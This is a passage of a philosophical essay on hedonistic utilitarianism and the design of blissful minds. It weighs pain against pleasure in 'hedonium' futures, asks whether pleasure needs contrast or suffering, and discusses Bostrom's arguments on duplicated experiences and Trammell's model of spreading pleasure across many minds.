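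Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison means anything yet. We couldn't say whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride without knowing how much pride equals one unit of fear, and he thinks pleasure and pain may be no easier to compare. One proposal is to count the smallest differences a subject can notice. But an engineer could build a machine that noticed huge numbers of tiny differences in pain, and it might not strike us as suffering especially badly.

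Knutsson also points out that H and D measure efficiency, not intensity, so they could be equal even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. That difference is crucial for anyone who thinks happiness can't make up for unbearable suffering. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the resources needed to make the hardware. If machines for producing pain took far fewer resources to design and build, a civilisation might get more pain than pleasure from the same total resources, even if both kinds of machine ran equally efficiently.

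Some neuroscience supports the idea that pleasure and pain aren't mirror images. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver argues that they depend on different core brain areas and are connected to desire in different ways. Rats with damage to their motivational system still made the facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar, though they no longer tried to get it. By contrast, Shriver thinks that nobody can suffer without wanting the suffering to stop. Shulman could accept all of this evidence because it concerns evolved brains, but it weakens the presumption that whatever holds for pain also holds for pleasure.

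In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding grants for the sake of argument that the best pleasure and the worst pain are equally intense, but denies that this makes them equally important. He argues that a tortured person urgently needs relief, while there is no such need to create happiness on an empty planet. He adds that evolution could also have biased us in favour of symmetry, since creatures that cling to life almost no matter what would want to believe that its pleasures make up for its pains. And he thinks disproportionately intense suffering could persist in a competitive future if it remained an effective way to motivate minds.

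### What the weighting does to a large future

Let w be the number of units of pleasure needed to make up for one unit of pain. If H and D are equal, the value of a future that contains only hedonium and dolorium is its pleasure minus w times its pain. Here are three such futures, each with 10,000 units of experience in total.

| Share of dolorium | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 10 | Value if w = 1,000 |
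|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +6,000 | −12,000 | −1,992,000 |
| 1% | +9,800 | +8,900 | −90,100 |
| 0.01% | +9,998 | +9,989 | +8,999 |

A future is better than an empty universe only if it contains more than w times as much hedonium as dolorium. Dolorium must therefore make up less than half of the two combined if w is 1, less than about 9% if w is 10, and less than about 0.1% if w is 1,000. If a civilisation will turn everything into either hedonium or dolorium, the same thresholds apply to the chance of dolorium. Someone who sets w at 1,000 should then prefer an empty universe unless that chance is below about one in a thousand.

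Shulman concluded that the future looks good for hedonistic utilitarians, because the expected quantity of hedonium need only be moderately larger than that of dolorium, and even weak benevolence might achieve this. That follows if w, the weight given to suffering relative to pleasure, is 1, but a weight of 10 or 1,000 would require much more reliable benevolence. The weight could also depend partly on how much energy it takes to produce pain and pleasure. If a joule could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, and each unit of pain also mattered ten times as much, hedonium would have to use over a hundred times as much energy as dolorium to outweigh it.

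Making the future bigger doesn't help if the proportions stay the same. With 1% dolorium and w at 1,000, a galaxy ten times as large is ten times as bad. One commenter on Shulman's post suggested that the share of dolorium might be hard to reduce, because a faction that wanted to make hedonium would be a natural target for extortion by rivals who threatened to make dolorium. Pearce's civilisation would have positive value for any finite w, as long as it kept every mind above zero and nobody outside it carried out such a threat.

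## Whether pleasure needs contrast or pain

Pearce's civilisation will sound impossible to anyone who thinks we need the sour to taste the sweet. That saying can mean at least five things, each with different implications for designing a blissful mind.

| Claim | What a blissful mind would need if the claim were true |
|---|---|
| Nobody can have the concept of pleasure without pain | Nothing, unless it has to think about its own pleasure |
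| Nobody can appreciate pleasure without having suffered | One past episode of suffering, or perhaps only a memory of one |
| Pleasure fades without change | Variation between pleasures, or regular forgetting |
| Pleasure is only relief from want | A constant supply of new wants |
| A life with lows is better in itself | Nothing for its pleasure, because the claim is that pleasure isn't all that matters |

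### Concepts and gratitude

A creature that had felt only pleasure would still feel it even if it had no word for it, just as people who had lived only in red light might have no word for red but would still see it. Newborn babies suck and relax their faces when they taste sugar, long before they have a concept of pleasure or pain. On the total view, the value of an experience depends on how it feels, not on whether the mind can describe it. Even if forming a concept requires different cases to compare, a mind whose pleasure varies between +70 and +100 has them.

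Appreciating something can mean enjoying it or recognising how lucky one is to have it. If it means enjoying it, the idea that people must suffer before they can appreciate pleasure looks false, since small children who have never known hardship love ice cream. Talking to Raal, Pearce applies the same reasoning to pain and says it would be absurd and offensive to tell people with chronic depression that they aren't really suffering because they have too little happiness to compare it with. The parallel isn't perfect, because many depressed people remember better times. Pleasure might also depend on contrast even if pain doesn't, though anyone who thinks so needs to explain the difference.

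Gratitude is a more plausible example of a pleasure that needs past suffering. Someone who has recovered from a long illness may delight in an ordinary morning that a healthy person wouldn't notice. But this delight depends on what the person remembers now. Someone who forgot the illness would lose the delight, and a healthy person with a convincing false memory of illness might gain it. So even if gratitude is a great pleasure, it needs at most one bad episode before a very long good life.

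Past suffering can also make people worse judges of pleasure. In Book IX of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that people whose pain has just stopped mistake the calm for pleasure. He compares them to someone who climbs from a lower region to a middle one and, having never seen the upper region, thinks they have reached the top. He later describes pleasures mixed with pain as "coloured by contrast, which exaggerates both light and shade".

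### Whether all pleasure is relief

If the calm after pain can be mistaken for pleasure, perhaps every pleasure is relief. On this view, we enjoy drinking because we were thirsty, and praise because we were worried about our work. An engineer could then produce pleasure only by first creating a want, and the pleasure might never make up for the want.

Plato uses smell as a counterexample to the view that pleasure needs pain. A pleasant smell comes on suddenly and can be very intense, but no pain comes before or after it. His *Philebus* adds beautiful colours, shapes and sounds, which we can enjoy without having felt the lack of them, and contrasts them with scratching an itch, which mixes pleasure and pain.

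Suppose someone walking home smells lilac and enjoys it, though they weren't longing for it. A defender of the theory that all pleasure is relief from a want has to say that they had a want they hadn't noticed, perhaps mild boredom, which the lilac relieved. People can fail to notice a discomfort, such as a refrigerator's whine. But if every pleasure counts as proof of a hidden want, no experience could count against the theory.

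Experiments on rats raised a similar problem for the theory that rewards work by reducing bodily needs. In 1950, the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn a task to get saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy and so did not reduce their need for food. A defender of the relief theory can still say that the rats craved sweetness, but would again be inferring the craving from the fact that the taste was rewarding.

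Plato also thought that pure pleasures were better than mixed ones. He argued that a little pure pleasure is better than a lot of mixed pleasure, just as a little pure white is whiter than a lot of white mixed with other colours. On the total view, though, a thirst worth −3 followed by a drink worth +10 comes to +7, which is more than a pure pleasure worth +2. So Plato gives a good reason to think that pleasure can exist without pain, but not that a hedonist should avoid every mixture of the two.

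Epicurus and Schopenhauer are usually cited for the view that nothing is better than the absence of pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls their views of pleasure broadly similar, but the two views have very different implications for hedonium. Epicurus held that once all pain has gone, pleasure can vary but not grow, and he considered this painless state the greatest pleasure. On his view, constant bliss is possible without contrast because it is simply calm. The ideal universe would contain as many untroubled minds as possible, and the difference between +70 and +100 would be an illusion.

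Schopenhauer took a much gloomier view, holding that we feel want directly and that satisfaction is only the end of a want, soon followed by boredom or a new want. If so, the valence vᵢ(t) in the formula for total value can never rise above zero, and the best possible total is zero, which an empty universe already has. This version of the relief theory is the only one of the five claims that would rule out positive hedonic value altogether.

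Magnus Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, thinks it plausible that an experience can't be better than wholly undisturbed. He cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports intense bliss from meditation, drugs and love, yet denies that pleasure exists as something positive. Thisdell has felt more kinds of bliss than most of us, so his testimony deserves some weight. But it is hard to know whether he is describing the bliss or interpreting it, since anyone who already thinks of pleasure as the removal of disturbance could describe the same state that way. Against Vinding's view, the lilac still seems better than the moment before it, when nothing was wrong.

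### How a bad day improves the others

Psychologists have tried to measure how much contrast matters. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, began as an account of how people rate things like the sizes of squares, and Parducci later applied it to happiness. On this theory, the rating of an event depends partly on where it falls between the worst and best events the person has in mind, and partly on how many of the others it beats:

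J = w(s − min)/(max − min) + (1 − w)(rank − 1)/(N − 1)

J is the rating from 0 to 1, s is the event's own value, N is the number of events, and the worst event has rank 1. The weight w sets how much the range matters compared with the ranking.

Suppose someone has four days worth 1, 8, 9 and 10, and w is 0.5. The day worth 8 gets a rating of 0.56. If we delete the worst day, the day worth 8 becomes the worst and its rating falls to 0. The average rating falls too, from 0.58 to 0.50, even though the three remaining days haven't changed. On this theory, the best life has many highs and a few lows.

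This is a precise version of the idea that lows improve the rest of life, but the lows need not be painful. Days worth 71, 78, 79 and 80 get the same ratings as days worth 1, 8, 9 and 10. If the range can include remembered or imagined days, nobody has to keep having bad ones.

A rating may also differ from the feeling it describes. People can call a mouse large and an elephant small without seeing the mouse as bigger, because they compare each animal with others of its kind. If we rate our days the same way, removing the worst day might lower our ratings of the others without making us feel worse.

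But contrast does sometimes seem to change how a sensation feels. Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of context*, applied heat to the arms of 16 volunteers in two sessions. Each trial brought either gentle warmth or moderately painful heat in one session, and either the same moderate heat or intense heat in the other. Volunteers rated each sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). They gave the moderate heat an average of −1.2 when the alternative was warmth and +1.1 when the alternative was intense heat. The moderate heat also produced a weaker skin response and less activity in brain regions associated with pain when the alternative was intense heat, so the volunteers probably weren't just using the scale differently.

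The study is good evidence that relief can make a mild pain pleasant, but it is poor advice for anyone who wants to maximise pleasure. Each session had equal numbers of its two kinds of trial. The intense heat averaged −4.0, so the session with relief in it averaged about −1.5. The gentle warmth averaged +2.6, so the other session averaged +0.7. Contrast made the moderate heat 2.3 points better, but the volunteers had to sit through the intense heat to get this benefit, and they dreaded it too. (The warmth was also the better of two outcomes, so some of its pleasantness may have come from contrast as well.)

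Being better off than others doesn't clearly make people happier either. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that unequal rewards made people less happy on average, even when they got more.

### Whether steady pleasure fades

People also get used to things. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* contrasts two theories of repeated reward. Reinforcement theory predicts more of the behaviour that produces the reward, while habituation theory predicts a weaker response. Both can be true at different times. A rat may press a lever more often as it learns that the lever delivers food, then less often as the food loses its appeal.

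In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the idea of a hedonic treadmill, on which people adapt to better circumstances and end up no happier. The best-known evidence came in 1978, when Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, which was not a significant difference. The winners also got less pleasure from everyday things such as talking with a friend. The accident victims averaged 2.96, so they had not fully adapted, though people often cite the study as proof that we adapt to anything.

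Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Napa Scollon revised the treadmill theory in 2006. They argued that most people's usual level of happiness is above neutral, that it differs between people, and that it can change. In a 17-year German survey, about a quarter of people had significantly different life satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five. Lucas found in 2007 that long-term disability lowered people's happiness by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, with little recovery afterwards.

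People who don't adapt to misfortune might still get used to good fortune and stop enjoying it. But if adaptation returns people to a level of happiness above neutral, they can be happy even though they adapt, and a designer could try to raise that level.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied what happens from minute to minute. They scanned 26 people who each made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The following equation accounted for about 47% of the variation in these ratings:

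H(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ Cⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ Eⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ Pⱼ

H(t) is happiness after choice t, and each sum runs over the choices j up to that point. C is the amount received from a guaranteed option, E is the average a chosen gamble would pay, and P is the prediction error, the actual payment minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ were all positive, and prediction errors had more effect than expectations. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so money received five choices ago had 8% of the effect of money received just now. The constant w₀ is a person's baseline mood, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* calls a happiness set point.

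The prediction error is where contrast comes in. Winning nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2, and happier if they could have lost £2. So it might seem that a mind whose rewards were always exactly as expected would get nothing from them. The equation gives a different answer. If every gamble has an expected payment r and pays exactly that, then every P is zero, but the expectation term remains:

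H(t) = w₀ + w₂r(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵗ⁻¹) = w₀ + w₂r(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.61, happiness rises and levels off at w₀ + 2.56w₂r. For a stream of guaranteed payments, w₁ replaces w₂ in the formula. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose that w₀ is 50, w₂ is 3 and w₃ is 5, with payments in pounds.

| Choice | Happiness if every choice pays £1, as expected | Happiness after one unexpected £1 on the first choice |
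|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 57.6 | 50.1 |

The surprise feels better at first but soon fades, while happiness from the steady stream levels off at about 57.7. If a person's expectations are accurate, good and bad surprises cancel out in the long run, so an uneven series of gambles produces the same average happiness as a smooth one with the same average payment.

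A mind could benefit from surprise indefinitely only if it kept expecting too little. If it expected nothing and received £1 every time, its happiness would level off at about 62.8. Humans would soon learn to expect the £1, but an engineer might build a mind that forgot the earlier payments.

The equation has held up well. Rutledge and colleagues tested it on 18,420 people who played a smartphone version of the game, and found positive weights for all three terms in every one of 92 groups. FORRT's replication atlas lists a preregistered 2021 replication that mostly confirmed the original results. But the equation treats w₀ as fixed, so it can't be used to predict whether a mind's baseline would slowly sink during years of steady reward. It does explain why the original players were no happier at the end of the game, even though their £20 had grown to an average of £28.51, because their happiness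 followed recent events rather than total winnings.

Later work makes steady reward look less promising. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a reward from its probability. Their 75 participants chose repeatedly between two cars, and in one version of the task the better car won 80% of the time. The participants' happiness depended on whether winning was a surprise, not on how much they won. These surprises helped them learn which car was better. If only such surprises affected happiness, the perfectly predictable stream would leave a mind at w₀.

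*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports, by contrast, that people doing perception tasks tend to feel better when they predict correctly. A correct prediction in such a task shows that they have understood what they see, whereas an unexpected payment is simply good news. Neither result shows that w₀ itself must be low.

### Why dissatisfaction might be useful

If humans adapt and compare, these tendencies may have evolved because they were useful. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulations to look for such a benefit. Their agents used reinforcement learning to search a grid for a square with food. The designers cared about the objective reward, which was 1 for each step on the food square. But they could train an agent on a subjective reward instead, which might subtract the agent's expectation from the objective reward or compare the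 objective reward with a fixed aspiration level.

On a seven-by-seven grid, agents that learned only from objective reward collected an average of 1,322 units in 2,500 steps, while agents that also compared their reward with a high aspiration level collected 2,097. The advantage was larger when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, agents that learned only from objective reward collected 840 units, while agents that used both comparison and expectations collected 2,846.

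A smaller example with four squares shows why comparison helps. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 on an empty square and +0.05 on the food. It values unvisited squares at 0, so each empty square it tries soon looks worse than the unvisited ones, and it keeps exploring. An agent without the aspiration level has no reason to prefer a new square and may wander back and forth.

Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a simple stand-in for happiness, and by that measure the most successful agents tended to be moderately unhappy. Aspirations that were too high led to misery and poor exploration. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 also failed, because it was content with every empty square and would probably never find the food.

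But the agents don't need negative rewards to learn well. As with the thorn in the foot, we can add 80 to every reward, so that an empty square gives +79.05 and the food gives +80.05. If unvisited squares still started at 0, the agent would probably stay on the first empty square it found, so we also have to raise the starting values to 8,000 (if each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before). The agent then makes the same choices as the original, with no reward below +79. The simpler agents in the experiment had no such optimistic starting values, so the study shows that disappointment helps an agent learn, but not that disappointing rewards have to be negative.

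### People who feel little pain

The best evidence that a good mood doesn't require regular pain comes from people like Jo Cameron. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes how she came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. She had also rated her pain after a hip replacement at 0 out of 10, except for a single 1, and Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". She scored 0 on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and the doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic. She told them she never panicked, even in a recent car accident.

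Cameron has two genetic variants that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects. One of the variants is a missing stretch of DNA. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) deleted the same stretch from one copy of the chromosome in human cells, which reduced the FAAH gene's activity by about half. The two studies don't establish exactly which effects of the variants make her cheerful.

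Cameron evidently didn't need much pain to enjoy life, and she enjoyed it without knowing that hers was unusual. She told Freethink in *Woman with rare gene mutations feels no pain, anxiety* that she had thought it was normal. She has had lows, though, and morphine once made her vomit for two days. She also has memory lapses. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh, which is a good reason to give a blissful mind some other warning of injury, such as Pearce's dips in happiness, but doesn't suggest that her pleasures were any weaker.

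Psychiatrists call a lastingly high mood hyperthymia, and Pearce distinguishes it from the mania of bipolar disorder, which can wreck people's lives. The existence of hyperthymic people suggests that humans can have a high baseline mood without needing ever larger rewards to maintain it. It doesn't show that the baseline could be raised without limit. A defender of contrast can also say that hyperthymic people's few bad days provide the contrast that pleasure needs, but then it would be odd that people with more bad days aren't happier.

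### Liking and wanting

Pearce points out that rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains developed effectively no tolerance, so brain stimulation seems to offer a pleasure that never fades. But he also says that the regions once called pleasure centres might be better described as desire centres. A rat that keeps pressing may want the stimulation without enjoying it.

The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating wanting from liking. In 1991, he and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a part of the brain, in rats, which made them eat greedily. The rats didn't lick their lips more when they tasted sugar, as they should have if the stimulation made food taste better. If anything, they showed more signs of dislike.

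The human evidence is also ambiguous. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a patient known as B-19 stimulate his own brain. B-19 once did so about 1,500 times in three hours, and he protested when Heath's team took the device away. Heath's group described the effect as pleasurable, but Berridge has argued that the published accounts don't clearly show that it felt good rather than just making B-19 want more. A case described by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in 2012 is more encouraging. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt almost overwhelmed by happiness when his stimulator was on a high setting, and he later asked for a setting slightly above his usual one.

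Experiments with dopamine, the brain chemical most closely associated with reward, also fit the distinction. Rutledge and colleagues note that changing people's dopamine levels doesn't by itself alter their overall mood. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that a drug that boosts dopamine amplified the effect of surprises on happiness. In terms of the equation, dopamine seems to act on w₃ more than on w₀. The opioid system is a better candidate for producing liking, and rats lick their lips more at sugar when opioids are injected into certain small regions of their brains. But people who take opioid drugs develop tolerance. The undiminished lever-pressing may therefore show only that wanting can last, and nobody has yet shown that the most intense liking can last too.

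### Whether a good life needs lows

Someone could accept that constant bliss is possible and still think a life with some misery would be better. They might think misery leads to more pleasure later, which is another claim about how pleasure works, or that misery is valuable in itself, which is incompatible with hedonism.

Stories are one source of this belief. Yudkowsky's essay *Serious Stories* (2009) begins with the standard advice that a story needs conflict. The essay complains that every utopia has been somewhere "you wouldn't actually want to live", as quoted in *how the ethisizer almost broke story*, a professional storyteller's response. If good stories need pain, and a good life should be worth telling stories about, then abolishing pain might make our lives worse. Yudkowsky considers whether stories about flawless heroes are dull because they lack striving rather than pain, and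 suggests that somebody might test this.

A detective story can grip us even if the detective enjoys every minute of the case. Tragedies are harder to replace, since nobody would recognise *King Lear* without the suffering. But loving *King Lear* doesn't mean we should want to be Lear, or that anyone should have to be. People in a happy world could keep the play, though they might find it baffling if they had lost the ability to understand grief.

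According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky thinks pleasure probably keeps its meaning without pain, because the brain has different systems for the two. Severe pain is currently much easier to produce than equally intense pleasure. Yudkowsky would rather correct this imbalance, by adding pleasures and removing only the worst and most pointless pains, than remove pain entirely. He doesn't know whether the correction would last.

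A more pessimistic essay, *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, claims that suffering gives life its urgency. It scores a life at 0.4 times its pleasure plus 0.6 times its meaning. The present world gets 0.70 for pleasure and 0.50 for meaning, or 0.58 overall. A nearly painless world gets 0.95 for pleasure but only 0.05 for meaning, or 0.41 overall. The nearly painless world scores lower only because the essay assumes that meaning would collapse. If meaning stayed at 0.50, that world would score 0.68. It would score lower than ours only if its meaning fell below about 0.33.

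Pearce expects the opposite, because depression tends to drain life of meaning, while intensely pleasant experiences tend to feel meaningful. This is plausible as a claim about how life feels, although a drug could make a trivial idea seem profound. He also asks us to imagine meeting an advanced civilisation that abolished suffering long ago and whose people live on gradients of bliss. Very few of us would urge them to bring suffering back, and Pearce takes this to show that we put up with suffering mainly because we are used to it. Someone who values lows could reply that these people are missing something, but that it would be rude to press lows on strangers. That person should then be willing to say that a parent who spares a child some pointless misery makes the child's life worse.

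Some people care less about avoiding lows than about progress, and think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total pleasure. On the total view, the two lives are equally good. But even if progress does matter, a life can improve while always being happy. A life that climbs from +70 to +100 improves more than one that climbs from −10 to +10.

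### From evolved brains to designed minds

Almost all of this evidence comes from humans and other animals. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing* suggests that felt wellbeing is a by-product of detecting when events turn out better or worse than predicted and the animal needs to change its behaviour. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* similarly holds that mood depends on the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes. An animal that stayed content forever after one good meal would soon starve, so these theories give a reason why human pleasure fades, but not why it must fade in a mind that never has to find food.

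Evidence about what is possible applies to designed minds better than evidence about what usually happens. One cheerful woman who feels almost no pain is enough to show that good moods don't require much of it. But we couldn't conclude that every possible mind would get used to a new house, even if a million people had. Human adaptation matters more if the designer copies human brains, because the copies might inherit it.

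If pleasure in every mind were just the detection of an improvement, a designer could not get around adaptation by changing how a mind is built. The human evidence only partly supports this view of pleasure. Surprises clearly affect happiness, but in Rutledge and colleagues' experiments expectations did too, even when players never learned the gamble's outcome.

Even if pleasure did need contrast, that would be a bigger problem for gradients of bliss than for hedonium. The beings Pearce imagines remember their lives and learn from them, so they would come to expect their good fortune and stop enjoying it. A simple mind that lost its memory every few seconds could have the same pleasant surprise again and again without needing to suffer.

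## How pleasure adds up across copies and minds

Suppose a trillion computers each run the same forgetful mind and give it the same pleasant surprise. The formula for total value has a separate entry for each mind, so this seems a trillion times as good as a single run. But if every computer goes through exactly the same states, there may be only one experience, produced by a trillion machines. Even if there are a trillion experiences, a builder still has to choose between many mild pleasures and a few ecstatic ones.

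### One experience or a trillion

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains that are identical down to the last atom and are in the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two identical experiences. On the view he calls Unification, there is only one, which either brain could have produced alone. The number of experiences is a separate question from the number of people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

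Bostrom first argues for Duplication by imagining someone deciding whether to copy a brain in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state already exists somewhere.

The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as cosmological evidence suggests it may be. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did. On Unification, we could never cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would already exist. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with that result. In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor called Bruno dismissed this as "wishful thinking" and suggested that ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are much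 rarer than others. If so, we could make a pleasure more common even though we couldn't bring it into existence. But if making a pleasure more common is better, a trillion runs may be better than one after all.

An infinite universe is also a problem for hedonistic utilitarians who accept Duplication. If there are already infinitely many pleasures and pains, the total is infinite or undefined, and adding a galaxy of hedonium doesn't change it. These utilitarians can avoid the problem by counting only the difference an action makes, which can be more than zero under Duplication.

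Bostrom's other main argument is about evidence. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers with faulty instruments would read 3.1 K. We trust our reading because, if the true figure is 2.7 K, observers who read 2.7 K should vastly outnumber those who read 3.1 K. But on Unification, each possible experience of reading either number exists exactly once, so neither reading is more common and ours is no evidence of the true temperature.

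Arnold Zuboff was the only philosopher Bostrom could find who had explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. If you started as the brain on the left, you never moved at any step, yet you end up on the right, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there could be two experiences at every stage, whichever brain we call yours.

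A more tempting argument for counting identical experiences once compares minds with books, but it supports Unification only if we already think of a running mind as the text rather than the reader. A trillion printed copies of a novel are still one novel. If an experience is a pattern of information, as many people who believe in digital minds suppose, running it again may be like printing another copy. But a novel is worth nothing until somebody reads it, and a trillion readers seem to get more enjoyment from it than one.

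### Splitting a computer in two

Anyone who counts each run needs to know what makes two runs separate. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one made of copper wires. He first draws an imaginary line along the middle of every wire. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation in along the line, splitting each wire into two thinner ones, and does the same to the memory and the logic gates. Finally, he moves the two halves apart. The original computer is now two computers, each running the whole program.

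Drawing an imaginary line can't create a mind, and neither can moving apart two machines that already work independently. So the second mind must have appeared when the insulation was added, even though no current was crossing the line at the time. The insulation changed only what would have happened in other circumstances. Before, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs without affecting the other.

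This would let a maker of hedonium double the number of blissful minds by slicing every wire lengthwise, and repeat the process until the wires were too thin to work reliably. If half a wire also needed half the power, each mind would use less energy with every cut. But the engineer would have to keep the halves separate throughout. Many computers contain duplicate parts to survive faults, but if each pair pools its output before the next step, there is still only one mind.

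Bostrom also asks what happens if the engineer splits only some of the parts. One duplicated logic gate is too simple to have an experience. As the split section grows, it becomes complex enough to support some experience of its own, and that part of the mind's experience exists twice. If the computer stays split for ten minutes of an hour-long concert, there are two experiences of those ten minutes and one of the rest.

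The case is more puzzling if the insulation leaks, letting signals through at random all over the computer. No part of the experience is then more separate than any other, so we can't say that some parts exist twice and others once. It would also be odd if one experience suddenly became two at some exact degree of leakiness. Bostrom concludes that there can be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as 1.78. A similar argument suggests that a single computer with unreliable parts might produce 0.85 of an experience, even if it happens to run its program perfectly.

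A mind with 0.85 of an experience wouldn't feel anything fainter or less pleasant. On Bostrom's account, there is less pleasure only in the way that there is less when one person enjoys a song than when two people do. A hedonist who agrees has to add a quantity qᵢ for each mind to the formula for total value:

V = Σᵢ qᵢ ∫ vᵢ(t) dt

The essay *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes instead that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. The lucky mind on unreliable hardware would then count in full. This principle is appealing, but if the parts became more and more random, at some point there would be no mind left, and the moral weight would have to fall from full to nothing all at once. Bostrom's fractions avoid this jump. The puzzle arises even for a single unreliable computer, so it isn't specific to counting copies.

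### If only different experiences count

Suppose each run of an experience of kind k has hedonic value vₖ, and there are nₖ runs. The total value is Σ nₖvₖ on Duplication and Σ vₖ on Unification, where the second sum includes each kind that occurs at least once.

Under the second total, the engineer has no reason to repeat the best moment, even on a different computer or a million years later. The best universe would hold as many different blissful minds as possible. The engineer might make one mind of the kind that produces the most pleasure per joule, then one of the next best kind, and so on until the energy ran out.

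This sounds much more attractive than endless copies, but it would give little reason to create novels or conversation. Unification merges only experiences that are exactly alike, so a trivial difference is enough to keep them separate. For example, 40 dots, each black or white, can form 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. If each mind saw a different pattern, a trillion otherwise identical moments of bliss would count as a trillion experiences. The only extra energy needed would be whatever it takes to see the dots.

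The dots won't satisfy people who find hedonium monotonous, because their complaint is about the value of near-copies, not the number of experiences. Forethought includes neglecting diversity among the mistakes that could be disastrous for a civilisation because, if diversity matters, a future of identical lives, each optimised for wellbeing, could lose nearly all its potential value.

### How happy to make each mind

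If every run counts in full, the builder can concentrate on getting the most pleasure from the available resources. Trammell (2019) argues in *The potatium shockwave* that making every mind as happy as possible may not achieve this. If each extra unit of intensity takes more resources than the last, self-replicating robots would produce more total welfare by filling the universe with mediocre experiences than by perfecting each planet before moving on.

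A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that a mind with pleasure w over its whole life costs f + wᵃ units of resources, and that all minds live equally long. The fixed cost f pays for whatever a mind needs in order to feel anything at all, and the exponent a sets how quickly extra pleasure gets more expensive. The pleasure per unit of cost is:

w / (f + wᵃ)

When a is above 1, this rises at first, because a happier mind makes better use of the fixed cost. It later falls, because intense pleasure gets too expensive. Setting the derivative to zero gives f + wᵃ = awᵃ, so the peak is at:

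w = (f/(a − 1))^(1/a)

At the peak, adding a small amount of pleasure takes the same resources whether the builder makes existing minds happier or makes more of them. With f = 4 and a = 2, the peak is at w = 2. The table compares several ways of using a budget of 800, allowing fractional numbers of minds. The last column gives the total after subtracting a critical level of 1.5 from each mind's pleasure.

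| Pleasure per mind | Cost per mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure | Total above a critical level of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 160 | 160 | −80 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 100 |
| 10 | 104 | 7.7 | 77 | 65 |
| 28.2 | 800 | 1 | 28 | 27 |

The hundred mild minds have far more pleasure in total than seven or eight minds that are five times as happy. How mild they should be depends a lot on f, the resources each mind needs regardless of its pleasure. If a is still 2, the best level of pleasure per mind is the square root of f, which is 0.2 when f is 0.04 and 10 when f is 100. If f were zero, the builder could always increase the total by making more minds with less pleasure each, so there would be no best level. So if consciousness takes a lot of machinery, such as memory and planning, the builder has a reason to make each conscious mind very happy.

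Trammell also argues that a finite time horizon pushes the builder towards more intense pleasure, because spreading through space has diminishing returns. A rough equivalent in the model is a builder that can reach only enough places for ten minds. Each mind then gets 80 units of resources and has a pleasure of about 8.7. The total of about 87 is the most that ten minds can produce, but it is less than half what a hundred mild minds would have produced.

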